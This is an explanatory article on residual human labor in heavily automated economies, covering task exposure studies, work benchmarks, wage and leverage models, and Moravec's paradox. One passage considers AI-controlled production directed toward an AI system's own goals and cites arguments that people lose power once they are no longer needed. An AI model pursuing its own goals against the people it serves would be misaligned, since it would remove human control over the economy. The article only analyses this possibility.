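# Residual Human Labor in Heavily Automated Economies and Human Bargaining Power

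## What is residual labor, and why might it give people bargaining power?

Residual labor is the paid work that people still do after machines have taken over most of an economy's tasks. It includes plumbers whose dexterity robots cannot match, cleaners who cost less than cleaning robots, singers whose audiences want a human voice, and notaries whose signatures are legally required. Economists mostly ask what such work would pay. A separate question is whether an economy run mainly on AI and robots would still depend on these workers enough for them to bargain for a say in how it is run.

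Much of the literature reasons from the limiting case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power and machinery. Residual labor could remain even then, because people may not use AI for everything it can do.

### Jobs, tasks and how a machine takes one over

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each a unit of work that an employer could assign to a person or a machine. Radiology is a common example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now", because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was mostly right about the software. US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, yet hospitals cannot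 find enough radiologists. Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, pointed to 26 tasks they have besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. But an aging population also needs more scans, so the demand for radiologists does not by itself prove that bundling tasks protects jobs.

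A worker's bargaining power depends on whether the employer can cheaply pull a task out of the bundle that makes up the job. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* says that labor markets "price jobs, not tasks". A summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance of a talk by the economist Luis Garicano gives several reasons why a bundle may hold together: someone has to synchronize the actions, what a worker learns on one task helps with the next, or the employer can measure only the joint result. A job made up of clearly separate tasks with checkable results lacks these protections, and the price of the work can collapse once AI can do the tasks well enough.

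Bundling can also hurt the worker. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighboring steps as one automated chain. Under comparative advantage, each step would go to the person or AI that gives up least by doing it. But in this model, a person may lose a step they were relatively good at because the steps on either side have been automated.

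A task passes to machines in three steps, which can be years apart. First, it becomes feasible, meaning that some system can do it to an acceptable standard. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, exposure scores, which rate how far AI could help with an occupation's tasks, mostly concern this step. Next, the machine has to become cheaper than the person. If a robot makes up a hotel room for $30 and a housekeeper does it for $6, the hotel will keep the housekeeper. The machine's cost includes opportunity cost, which is what the owner gives up by not putting it to its best other use, so using a data center for bookkeeping is expensive if it could be designing drugs instead. The last step is adoption. Firms have to clean their data, redesign how work flows and move staff around before AI is useful to them, and AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that they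 will not do so if it costs too much.

### Why a task stays with people

Four reasons can keep a task in human hands, and they differ in what would end them.

The simplest reason some work is still left to people is that no machine can do it. In 2022, Brynjolfsson gave the examples of comforting a baby, finding a way through a cluttered forest and picking the ripest blueberry from a bush. As research advances, machines become able to do more of this work, and experts have often misjudged the pace, both overestimating and underestimating it.

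People may also keep doing a task because a machine that can do it costs more. This lasts only while people are cheaper, and workers can stay cheaper by accepting lower pay, so a job can survive while its pay falls toward zero. People who expect plenty of work after AGI usually have some version of this reason in mind.

Some buyers want a person to do the work. A better machine does little to replace that person, since part of what the buyer pays for is that a human did it. The work then depends on buyers' tastes and on their having money to spend.

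Finally, the law may require a person to do a job, as it does for judges and airline pilots. Such a job is only as secure as that law. It is hard to rely on these jobs for political power, because people already need political power to keep the law in place.

Many tasks have more than one of these protections. For example, passengers might refuse to board a plane without pilots even if the law allowed it. The list of human tasks can also grow. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60 percent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Economists disagree about whether new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than AI will keep appearing.

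### The economics of pay

A worker's marginal product is the extra output from adding that worker and changing nothing else. If ten bakers make 1,000 loaves a day and eleven make 1,060, the eleventh has a marginal product of 60 loaves. If the bakers are interchangeable, competition among employers tends to pull the wage of all eleven toward the value of those 60 loaves.

Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the marginal product of the other. A bulldozer complements its driver, who is worth far more to a builder than the same person with a shovel. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one lowers the marginal product of the other, as self-checkout machines do to cashiers.

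The elasticity of substitution measures how easily production can replace one input with another. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of machines and firms respond by using 5 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below one, a scarce input limits total output, much as a haulage firm with a hundred trucks and three drivers can send out only three trucks. When it is above one, firms can largely work around the shortage.

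The labor share is the part of income that goes to workers. If a firm adds $100 of value and pays $60 of it in wages and benefits, its labor share is 60 percent.

Official figures for late 2026 show that the US economy still employs nearly everyone who looks for work. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, and unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). In October, 59.3 percent of civilians aged 16 and over had a job (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). The labor share looks worse. It was 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). AI cannot be the only cause, since Brynjolfsson was already writing about a declining labor share in 2022.

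### The claim that being needed brings power

Brynjolfsson's essay contains the best-known statement of the hopeful view. He argues that when AI extends what people can do, they "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power" in both the labor market and politics. People lose this power in both if AI instead copies what they already do, because employers can then replace them.

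Brynjolfsson argues that people gain bargaining power from what they know. Historically, most of the knowledge needed for production has been in people's heads. No one person could know enough to run even a medium-sized business, and no one could legally buy the knowledge away from the person who had it. Economists who study incomplete contracts (agreements that cannot foresee every situation) have shown that whoever controls an asset the others cannot do without gains bargaining power. Brynjolfsson applies this to know-how, arguing that the person who has it can command a higher income and a voice in decisions. Once a firm has turned the know-how into software, someone can own it, copy it and concentrate it.

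Brynjolfsson uses "Turing Trap" to mean the end state of automation that replaces human labor, in which people without power cannot improve their position. A fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but the recipients would have little power to stop anyone from changing the arrangement later.

Others take the pessimistic side of this argument much further, claiming that people lose power when they are no longer needed, whatever institutions exist at the time. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, cites the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors, who argued in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thinking, and that automation ends this reliance.

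Being needed might be enough to give people power, or it might be necessary for power, and either claim could be true without the other. Slavery is a hard case for the first, more hopeful claim, because plantation owners could not have produced anything without enslaved workers, who had almost no say in anything. The second, more pessimistic claim has trouble explaining retired people, who vote and collect pensions though few employers need them. A pessimist can reply that retirees live in states that still depend on other people's work. Both cases suggest that power depends on more than being needed. For being needed to give them power, people must be able to withhold what the other side needs.

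### A wage is not leverage

Leverage is the ability to get better terms by withholding something the other side needs or by imposing a loss on it. Workers' leverage depends on how much the other side would lose if they all stopped work at once, while a wage reflects what one more worker adds. Leverage can therefore rise while wages fall, or fall while wages rise.

A small calculation makes this visible. Let output Y come from machinery K and labor L through a standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution σ:

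Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

In a hypothetical economy, labor stays fixed at one unit, workers are paid their marginal product, and machinery grows a hundredfold. If all the workers stop working, the economy produces only what the machines can produce alone.

| Elasticity of substitution | Machinery | Wage | Labor share | Output lost if all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
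| 2 | 100 | 2.75 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.96 | 99% | 100% |

With an elasticity of 2, the wage rises five and a half times, while the loss from a total walkout falls from three-quarters of output to about a sixth. With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage rises only roughly fourfold, but a walkout still stops all output. The better-paid workers are therefore in the weaker bargaining position, though they still have some power. A total walkout by them would reduce output by 5.25 units, compared with 0.75 before, so if they bargained together they could still ask for a good deal of money.

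These numbers also show that labor can complement machinery without being indispensable, whereas Brynjolfsson's argument treats the first as guaranteeing the second. In the elasticity-2 rows, labor and machinery are complements because more machinery raises the wage, yet production can do without most of what labor adds. People who earn more because they work alongside AI may therefore still be dispensable to the economy. The calculation is highly simplified. It has one kind of worker and no stockpiles, and it treats a walkout as permanent, whereas the outcome of a real one depends heavily on how long each side can hold out.

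Portrait painting and fruit picking show the same split between what workers earn and how much disruption they could cause by stopping work. A celebrated portrait painter may earn a fortune, but factories would keep running if every portrait painter stopped. Fruit pickers earn little because each of them is easy to replace, but if they all stopped at harvest time, the crop would rot. The pickers have this power only if they can act together, and bargaining theorists have a precise result about that condition.

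The outcome of bargaining depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side would have if bargaining failed. Mohseni proves, in a model of bargaining between people and AI, that if a buyer can get an input from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only its disagreement payoff, however badly the buyer needs the input. This happens because the groups undercut one another until none of them gains anything from the deal. A coalition that controls the whole supply can do better because it holds a chokepoint, an input that production needs and that nobody outside the group can sell. Other people gain from the chokepoint only if its owners choose to share the benefits.

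### Who is on the other side of the table

"AI-controlled production" can mean production that AI systems direct for their owners, or production that they direct toward their own goals. Mohseni distinguishes the two, arguing that as long as AI remains a tool, workers are bargaining with whoever controls it. In 2026, employees still bargain with other people.

Which kinds of residual labor could carry any leverage depends on whether people are bargaining with human owners or with an AI system pursuing its own goals. Human owners may want a human doctor or a live concert, and they live under laws that other people help to make. All four reasons for keeping a task human can therefore influence them, though the wish for a live concert would do so only weakly. An AI system would presumably have no taste for human singers, and a law requiring human notaries would bind it only as far as someone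 could enforce the law. It would depend on people for work that its production physically required and that machines could not yet do, or could not do as cheaply, such as running a power grid or repairing the equipment in a chip factory. A grid technician in such an economy might earn no more than a singer, despite doing work that the AI system needed.

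## What do task-exposure studies show about the work AI can and cannot do?

To learn which work will stay with people, economists usually start by measuring how exposed each job is to AI. They can rate lists of tasks, examine records of what people ask AI to do, or give AI a paid job and judge the result. These methods give widely different answers, even for the same occupation.

### Rating lists of tasks

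Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford made the best-known early forecast of automation in 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine traits of each job, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 US occupations. Occupations that scored above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers, and Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do those jobs within a decade or two.

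More than a decade later, US unemployment is still low. That does not quite refute the forecast, which concerned what would become technically possible, not how many jobs would disappear. But the method treated each occupation as either automatable or not, although most jobs mix tasks of both kinds. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate in 2016 using data on individual workers' tasks, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 percent across 21 OECD countries. Forecasts about offshoring had gone wrong in a similar way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted in a March 2026 labor-market study that a prominent earlier analysis had found about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years after that analysis, most of those jobs were still growing healthily.

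In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated tasks instead of whole jobs, using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what each occupation involves. Human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scored 1 if an LLM could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. On these ratings, about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. Exposure rose slightly with the preparation a job requires, whereas Frey and Osborne had found the greatest risk in jobs that need little education.

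The table below uses a medical assistant's job to show how task ratings become a job score. The rating for drug refills comes from Eloundou and colleagues, and the other numbers are hypothetical. The last column is for a second measure, explained in the next part.

| Task | Share of working time | Rating | Weight for actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing drug refills | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Writing up patient notes | 20% | 1 | 0.5 |
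| Booking appointments | 20% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Taking blood pressure, preparing patients | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning instruments | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Score for the whole job | | 40% | 10% |

To get the job score, a researcher multiplies each rating by the task's share of working time and adds up the results: 10 percent for refills, 20 for notes and 10 for appointments. The total of 40 percent is a weighted measure of exposure, not the part of the job that AI could do. If AI halved the time spent on every exposed task, the assistant would save a quarter of the working day, so three assistants could do what four do now. The clinic might then dismiss one assistant or see more patients. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to predict which. Their measure does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, and they warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation.

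### Records of actual use

Anthropic's March study started from the same ratings and measured which feasible tasks people already give to Claude. Anthropic calls this measure observed exposure. A task counts only if the LLM ratings class it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight when people hand it over completely and half weight when they work on it with the AI. For the medical assistant, refills get no weight because Anthropic had not seen Claude handle them. Note-writing gets half weight, on the assumption that assistants draft notes with the AI's help. The job's score therefore drops from 40 percent to 10 percent.

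Real occupations show similar gaps. LLMs could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33 percent of it. In architecture and engineering, theoretical exposure was 85 percent, but Euronews (2026) reports that observed use was only 5 percent of that potential. Anthropic suggests that the causes include legal limits, missing software, the need for a person to check the work, and shortcomings of the models themselves.

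The 2023 ratings have held up well in one respect. About 97 percent of the Claude use that Anthropic could match to tasks was for tasks rated at least partly feasible. But chat records could hardly have shown that the ratings were wrong about cooking or roofing, because neither can be done in a chat.

For the newest edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked roughly 9,700 regular users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked the answers to their Claude usage. Their estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. But the respondents were far from typical workers, since about 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees.

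Workers with at least 15 years of experience were more skeptical, putting AI's share about 10 percentage points lower than first-year workers did. Respondents most often named judgment and knowledge of the context as things AI would never be able to do, and experienced workers in particular mentioned building trust and managing people. Experienced workers may know their jobs better than newcomers do, but they also have more to lose if they are wrong, and a survey cannot show which of these explains their skepticism.

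The same report contains a sign that people are doing less of the work on tasks they used to share with AI. In the ordinary chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, which works more independently, the median session for the same task contains one human instruction. The observed-exposure measure gives such a task half weight when a person and AI share the work and full weight when AI works more independently, so a job's score can rise without AI taking on any new kind of task.

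### Tests on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested the quality of AI's work directly, which exposure ratings and records of use do not. Experts compared the AI's work with a professional's on tasks collected from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks covered 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The best models of 2025 were close to the professionals in quality, and OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten them in about 71 percent of comparisons. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and in *GPT-6 Astra* it describes that model as state of the art on professional work.

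A harder test gives a much lower number. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents whole freelance projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans and data analyses. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the method. The 240 projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, who had spent a median of 11.5 hours on each and charged a median of $200. Three human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

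When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's score is the highest published so far, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable. Part of the increase came from better conditions. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 had $150, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts.

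A client would often notice the failures at once. In the first round of tests, nearly half of the failed projects were of amateur quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Later models fail in subtler ways. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. Catching the mismatch required opening the model in the right software, which an automated judge failed to do reliably. When the Center for AI Safety used such a judge to evaluate GPT-5.5's work, the judge passed almost three times as many projects as people did.

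On this benchmark, AI's success rate does not fall as projects take humans longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet they cannot reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether people will keep doing it.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index produce such different results mainly because GDPval requires a single well-specified piece of work, while the Remote Labor Index requires everything a paying client ordered. Neither covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean AI could do a digital profession from end to end. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical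 work, projects whose results take months to judge, and work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring.

The research group Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, to get closer to the conditions of a real job. In February 2026, a researcher there tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the requirements on a broader set of tasks. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Work that meets about two-thirds of the requirements may save an employer time or may just shift the effort to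 finding what is missing, but the employer has to keep someone on in either case.

### Which jobs come out lowest

All the studies described so far are about software, except Frey and Osborne's. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) applied a similar method to robots, rating how well existing machines can do each physical task. Comparing the four occupational rankings shows how much they depend on the technology the raters had in mind.

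| Study | Among the most exposed | Among the least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Telemarketers, restaurant cooks | Recreational therapists, surgeons |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Writers, interpreters | Dishwashers, motorcycle mechanics, power-line installers |
| Anthropic, use of Claude, 2026 | Programmers, customer service representatives | Cooks, lifeguards, dishwashers, motorcycle mechanics |
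| Anthropic, robots, 2026 | Drivers, warehouse workers | Nurses, general repairers |

The two LLM rankings agree closely at the bottom, but they share some of their data. A task that the 2023 ratings class as infeasible can't count toward observed exposure, even if people use Claude for it. The rankings agree less at the top, as the example of engineers shows.

The ranking of occupations by exposure to automation partly reversed between 2013 and 2026. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 96 percent probability of automation and computer programmers 48 percent. In the 2026 Claude data, programmers rank first, with about 75 percent of their work covered, and cooks are among the 30 percent of workers with none. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that the 2013 estimates were a poor guide for anyone choosing programming over cooking to avoid automation.

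Repair work is the least exposed across the recent rankings. Motorcycle mechanics have no exposure to LLMs in either study, and general repairers have little exposure to robots. Nurses also have little exposure to robots, though they do plenty of paperwork that an LLM could speed up. Anthropic estimates that about 80 percent of US working time goes to tasks that robots or LLMs can do in at least some settings. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack.

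Low exposure to AI has not meant high pay. Just before ChatGPT came out, workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs earned 47 percent more on average than those with no observed exposure, and they were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Low exposure is also a poor guide to workers' bargaining power. Dishwashers and power-line installers both score zero on the 2023 exposure ratings, but a country could manage far longer without dishwashers than without people to repair its power lines.

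### Employment and pay in exposed jobs

If exposure scores identify the jobs that AI is taking over, those jobs should be losing workers or paying less than others. Anthropic looked for evidence of this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The study checked whether the gap in unemployment rates between workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs and workers with no exposure had widened since late 2022. The change was too small to distinguish from zero. The study would have detected a widening of about one percentage point, so it rules out a white-collar recession on the scale of 2008, at least up to early 2026, but it could have missed slower or smaller losses.

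Other broad studies have also found little effect. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations in the US workforce through 2025 and found no unusual change. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and they ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work for hours on their own.

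The results for young people are more worrying. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in records from the payroll company ADP that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6 to 16 percent, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Anthropic similarly found in the household survey that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, while the rate for those over 25 had not dropped.

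It is still hard to tell how much of this AI caused. Anthropic's estimate is barely statistically significant, and the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. Some of the decline could also reflect technology companies cutting back after the 2021 hiring boom, since programmers are among the most exposed workers, but Brynjolfsson and his coauthors still found a decline after excluding technology firms. The age pattern is consistent with AI replacing textbook knowledge before experience, but it would also appear in any slump in which firms stop hiring and keep their existing staff.

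*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where AI use is extreme. By August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and junior roles were a shrinking share of its technical job openings. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and less on technical knowledge. Human attention has become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. This is one fast-growing firm that sells AI, so its experience may be a poor guide to what would happen at a hospital or an insurer.

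The effects are easier to see among freelancers, who have no employer to cushion them. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed categories. In those categories, freelancers' education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who would get the work, while their requested hourly rate became more useful.

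That second finding matters more for bargaining than the fall in demand. Clients who choose on price are treating freelancers as interchangeable, which in Mohseni's model leaves sellers without bargaining power unless they band together. Some freelancers are doing better, however. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on projects that involve AI. Both companies stand to gain from that result, but the two findings are compatible, since clients could be paying more for people who direct AI and less for those whose work resembles its output.

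The losses are therefore real in at least one market and probable among young workers elsewhere, but they are still small compared with the exposure scores. Computing jobs have a theoretical exposure of 94 percent, and unemployment in them has come nowhere near that level. The usage-based scores seem somewhat more informative. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of an occupation's growth by 2034 are 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, whereas the 2023 ratings alone have no relationship with the projections.

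### From "least exposed now" to "human longest"

Within office work, there is some evidence that the jobs at the bottom of an exposure ranking are the ones people will keep longest. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI improves gradually across nearly all of them and seldom leaps ahead on a few. If AI improves at about the same speed on every task, the tasks it does worst today should be among the last it masters.

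Exposure scores become outdated quickly. The 2023 ratings describe tools of the GPT-3.5 generation, which could not operate a computer, but researchers still use them as the standard measure of what is feasible. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold within a year. A task may be at the bottom of an exposure ranking only because no one has reassessed it.

Rankings based on LLMs also don't measure exposure to robots. Drivers and warehouse workers rank low on exposure to LLMs but near the top of the robot index. A method that scores only existing tasks will also tend to miss the new work people move on to. Employees who supervise AI agents, for example, are doing work that O*NET did not list when raters scored its tasks.

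Some tasks that AI could do would cost more to automate than firms would save in wages. In 2024, Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere studied this for computer vision, software that recognizes things in images. They estimated what it would cost a firm to build and run a good enough system for each visual task, and compared this with the wages it would save. At the prices of the time, automation was worthwhile for tasks that made up only 23 percent of the wages US firms paid for visual work. In their example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A system that did this perfectly would save the bakery around $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

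The 23 percent figure is almost certainly too low today because prices have fallen. In the study, most of the cost came from training and maintaining a specialized system, whereas a bakery in 2026 can send a photograph to a general-purpose model for almost nothing. Svanberg and colleagues expected machines to become the cheaper choice for half of all vision tasks by 2026 if costs halved every year, and the price of using AI models has fallen faster than that. The share will not have reached 100 percent, because the bakery still has to install a camera, act on the answer and deal with mistakes, and a cheaper model does not reduce those costs.

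The Remote Labor Index allows a similar rough calculation. The average project cost $633 when a freelancer did it. If a client tried Fable 5 first, spent the full $150, and hired the freelancer in the 84 percent of cases where the AI fails, the average bill would be about $683, more than going straight to the freelancer. If the AI cost only $15, the bill would fall to $548. Even if the AI were free, the client would save no more than 16 percent, and less after counting the time spent checking its work. Cheaper AI helps the client only up to a point, after which the freelancers' position depends on how often the AI succeeds.

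Robots are at an earlier stage, and price is still the main obstacle. They can do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in the US economy, mostly in limited settings, but Anthropic finds them cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, gives the example of welding. A robot with a camera can already weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

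## Are physical tasks the last that machines will master?

Repair work has the least exposure in the recent rankings. Many AI researchers would have expected this from the old rule of thumb that tasks people find hard are easy to automate, and vice versa. If the rule is right, plumbers and nurses will still have work long after lawyers and programmers have lost theirs, and most residual labor will be physical.

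### The evolutionary argument

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but very hard, if not impossible, to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This rule is now known as Moravec's paradox. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who quotes the passage in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, thinks the rule is wrong but sees why it appeals to people. Moravec's evolutionary story is that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. In his account, people are therefore superb at seeing and moving without noticing it, while reasoning seems difficult only because they have not yet mastered it.

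Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) uses this story to forecast which jobs AI will take over first. The brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about as many as one Nvidia H100 chip, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, which amounts to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations of training. The leading AI models of 2024 had used more than that, on far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Erdil concludes that wherever people still outperform AI, their brains must be using better algorithms.

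Evolution cannot have stored our skills in our genes, because the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, while the brain's connections hold something like 100 terabytes. It could instead improve how the brain learns, along with the eyes and hands it learns with. It did so mainly for skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction. Animals have communicated for a very long time, but an animal gains little by being good at it when the others are bad at it. Selection for communication was therefore never strong, and computers exchange information far faster than people do.

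Erdil also proposes identifying the skills that evolution has refined by how little people differ in them. Nearly everyone walks well, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. The wider the gap between the best people and typical people with the same training, the earlier he expects AI to take over the task. This test can contradict the theory behind it. Surgeons differ a good deal in skill, which implies that AI would take over surgery early, but Erdil expects that to happen late because surgery takes dexterity.

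Erdil expects AI to first take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and some of what senior managers do. He expects it to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. He does not count teachers' and pharmacists' jobs among the safe ones, even though they are mostly done in person, because they need little dexterity.

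### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one rating against the other. The result would depend on which tasks were in the sample, and he thinks AI researchers consider only the ones that interest them. He thinks they ignore tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting stock prices.

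Leaving out tasks that are easy for both people and AI, or hard for both, can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for AI. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI. Without the first two groups, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other.

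This is a good objection to the paradox as a law about intelligence, but it matters less for the labor market. Employers rarely pay for tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or for tasks that no one can do. The paid work that remains after a wave of automation will consist largely of things people can do and machines cannot, or cannot do cheaply. But that is true almost by definition, so it doesn't help predict which of those tasks will be automated next.

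Computer vision is a more damaging case. Seeing used to be a standard example of the paradox, until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning before Moravec published his book, but they lacked graphics chips to run it on. Machines then learned this ancient skill quickly, a decade before chatbots could hold a decent conversation. Erdil's theory would suggest the opposite order. He can reply that data matters too, since he expects AI to master a task earlier when it can train on much more data than a person sees. But then the availability of data explains much of what evolution was supposed to explain.

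Narayanan also doubts the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in the 1970s and failed on messier problems. Narayanan thinks that reasoning in open-ended fields needs common sense, and that the problem of building AI that can replace human experts in law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved".

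That judgment looks too strong after the results of 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a theoretical computer science problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour AI research tasks unaided in October, twice the March figure.

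Narayanan's fallback argument is stronger. He suggests that AI reasoning may be limited in areas such as legal argument, where answers can't be checked quickly and accurately as they can in chess. A computer can check a proof, but it can't mark a research proposal right or wrong. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI models chose between pairs of safety research proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Some desk work that nobody can score may therefore outlast a good deal of physical work.

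For workers in physical jobs, Narayanan's warning is that the paradox offers false comfort. Robotics could have its own 2012.

### What robots could do at the start of 2026

In many impressive robot videos, someone is steering the robot by remote control, or the robot has practiced one task in one room. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review published by Epoch AI in February, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks by what the best available robot could do without human control. This criterion excludes the large majority of industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements or have a human operator.

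| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
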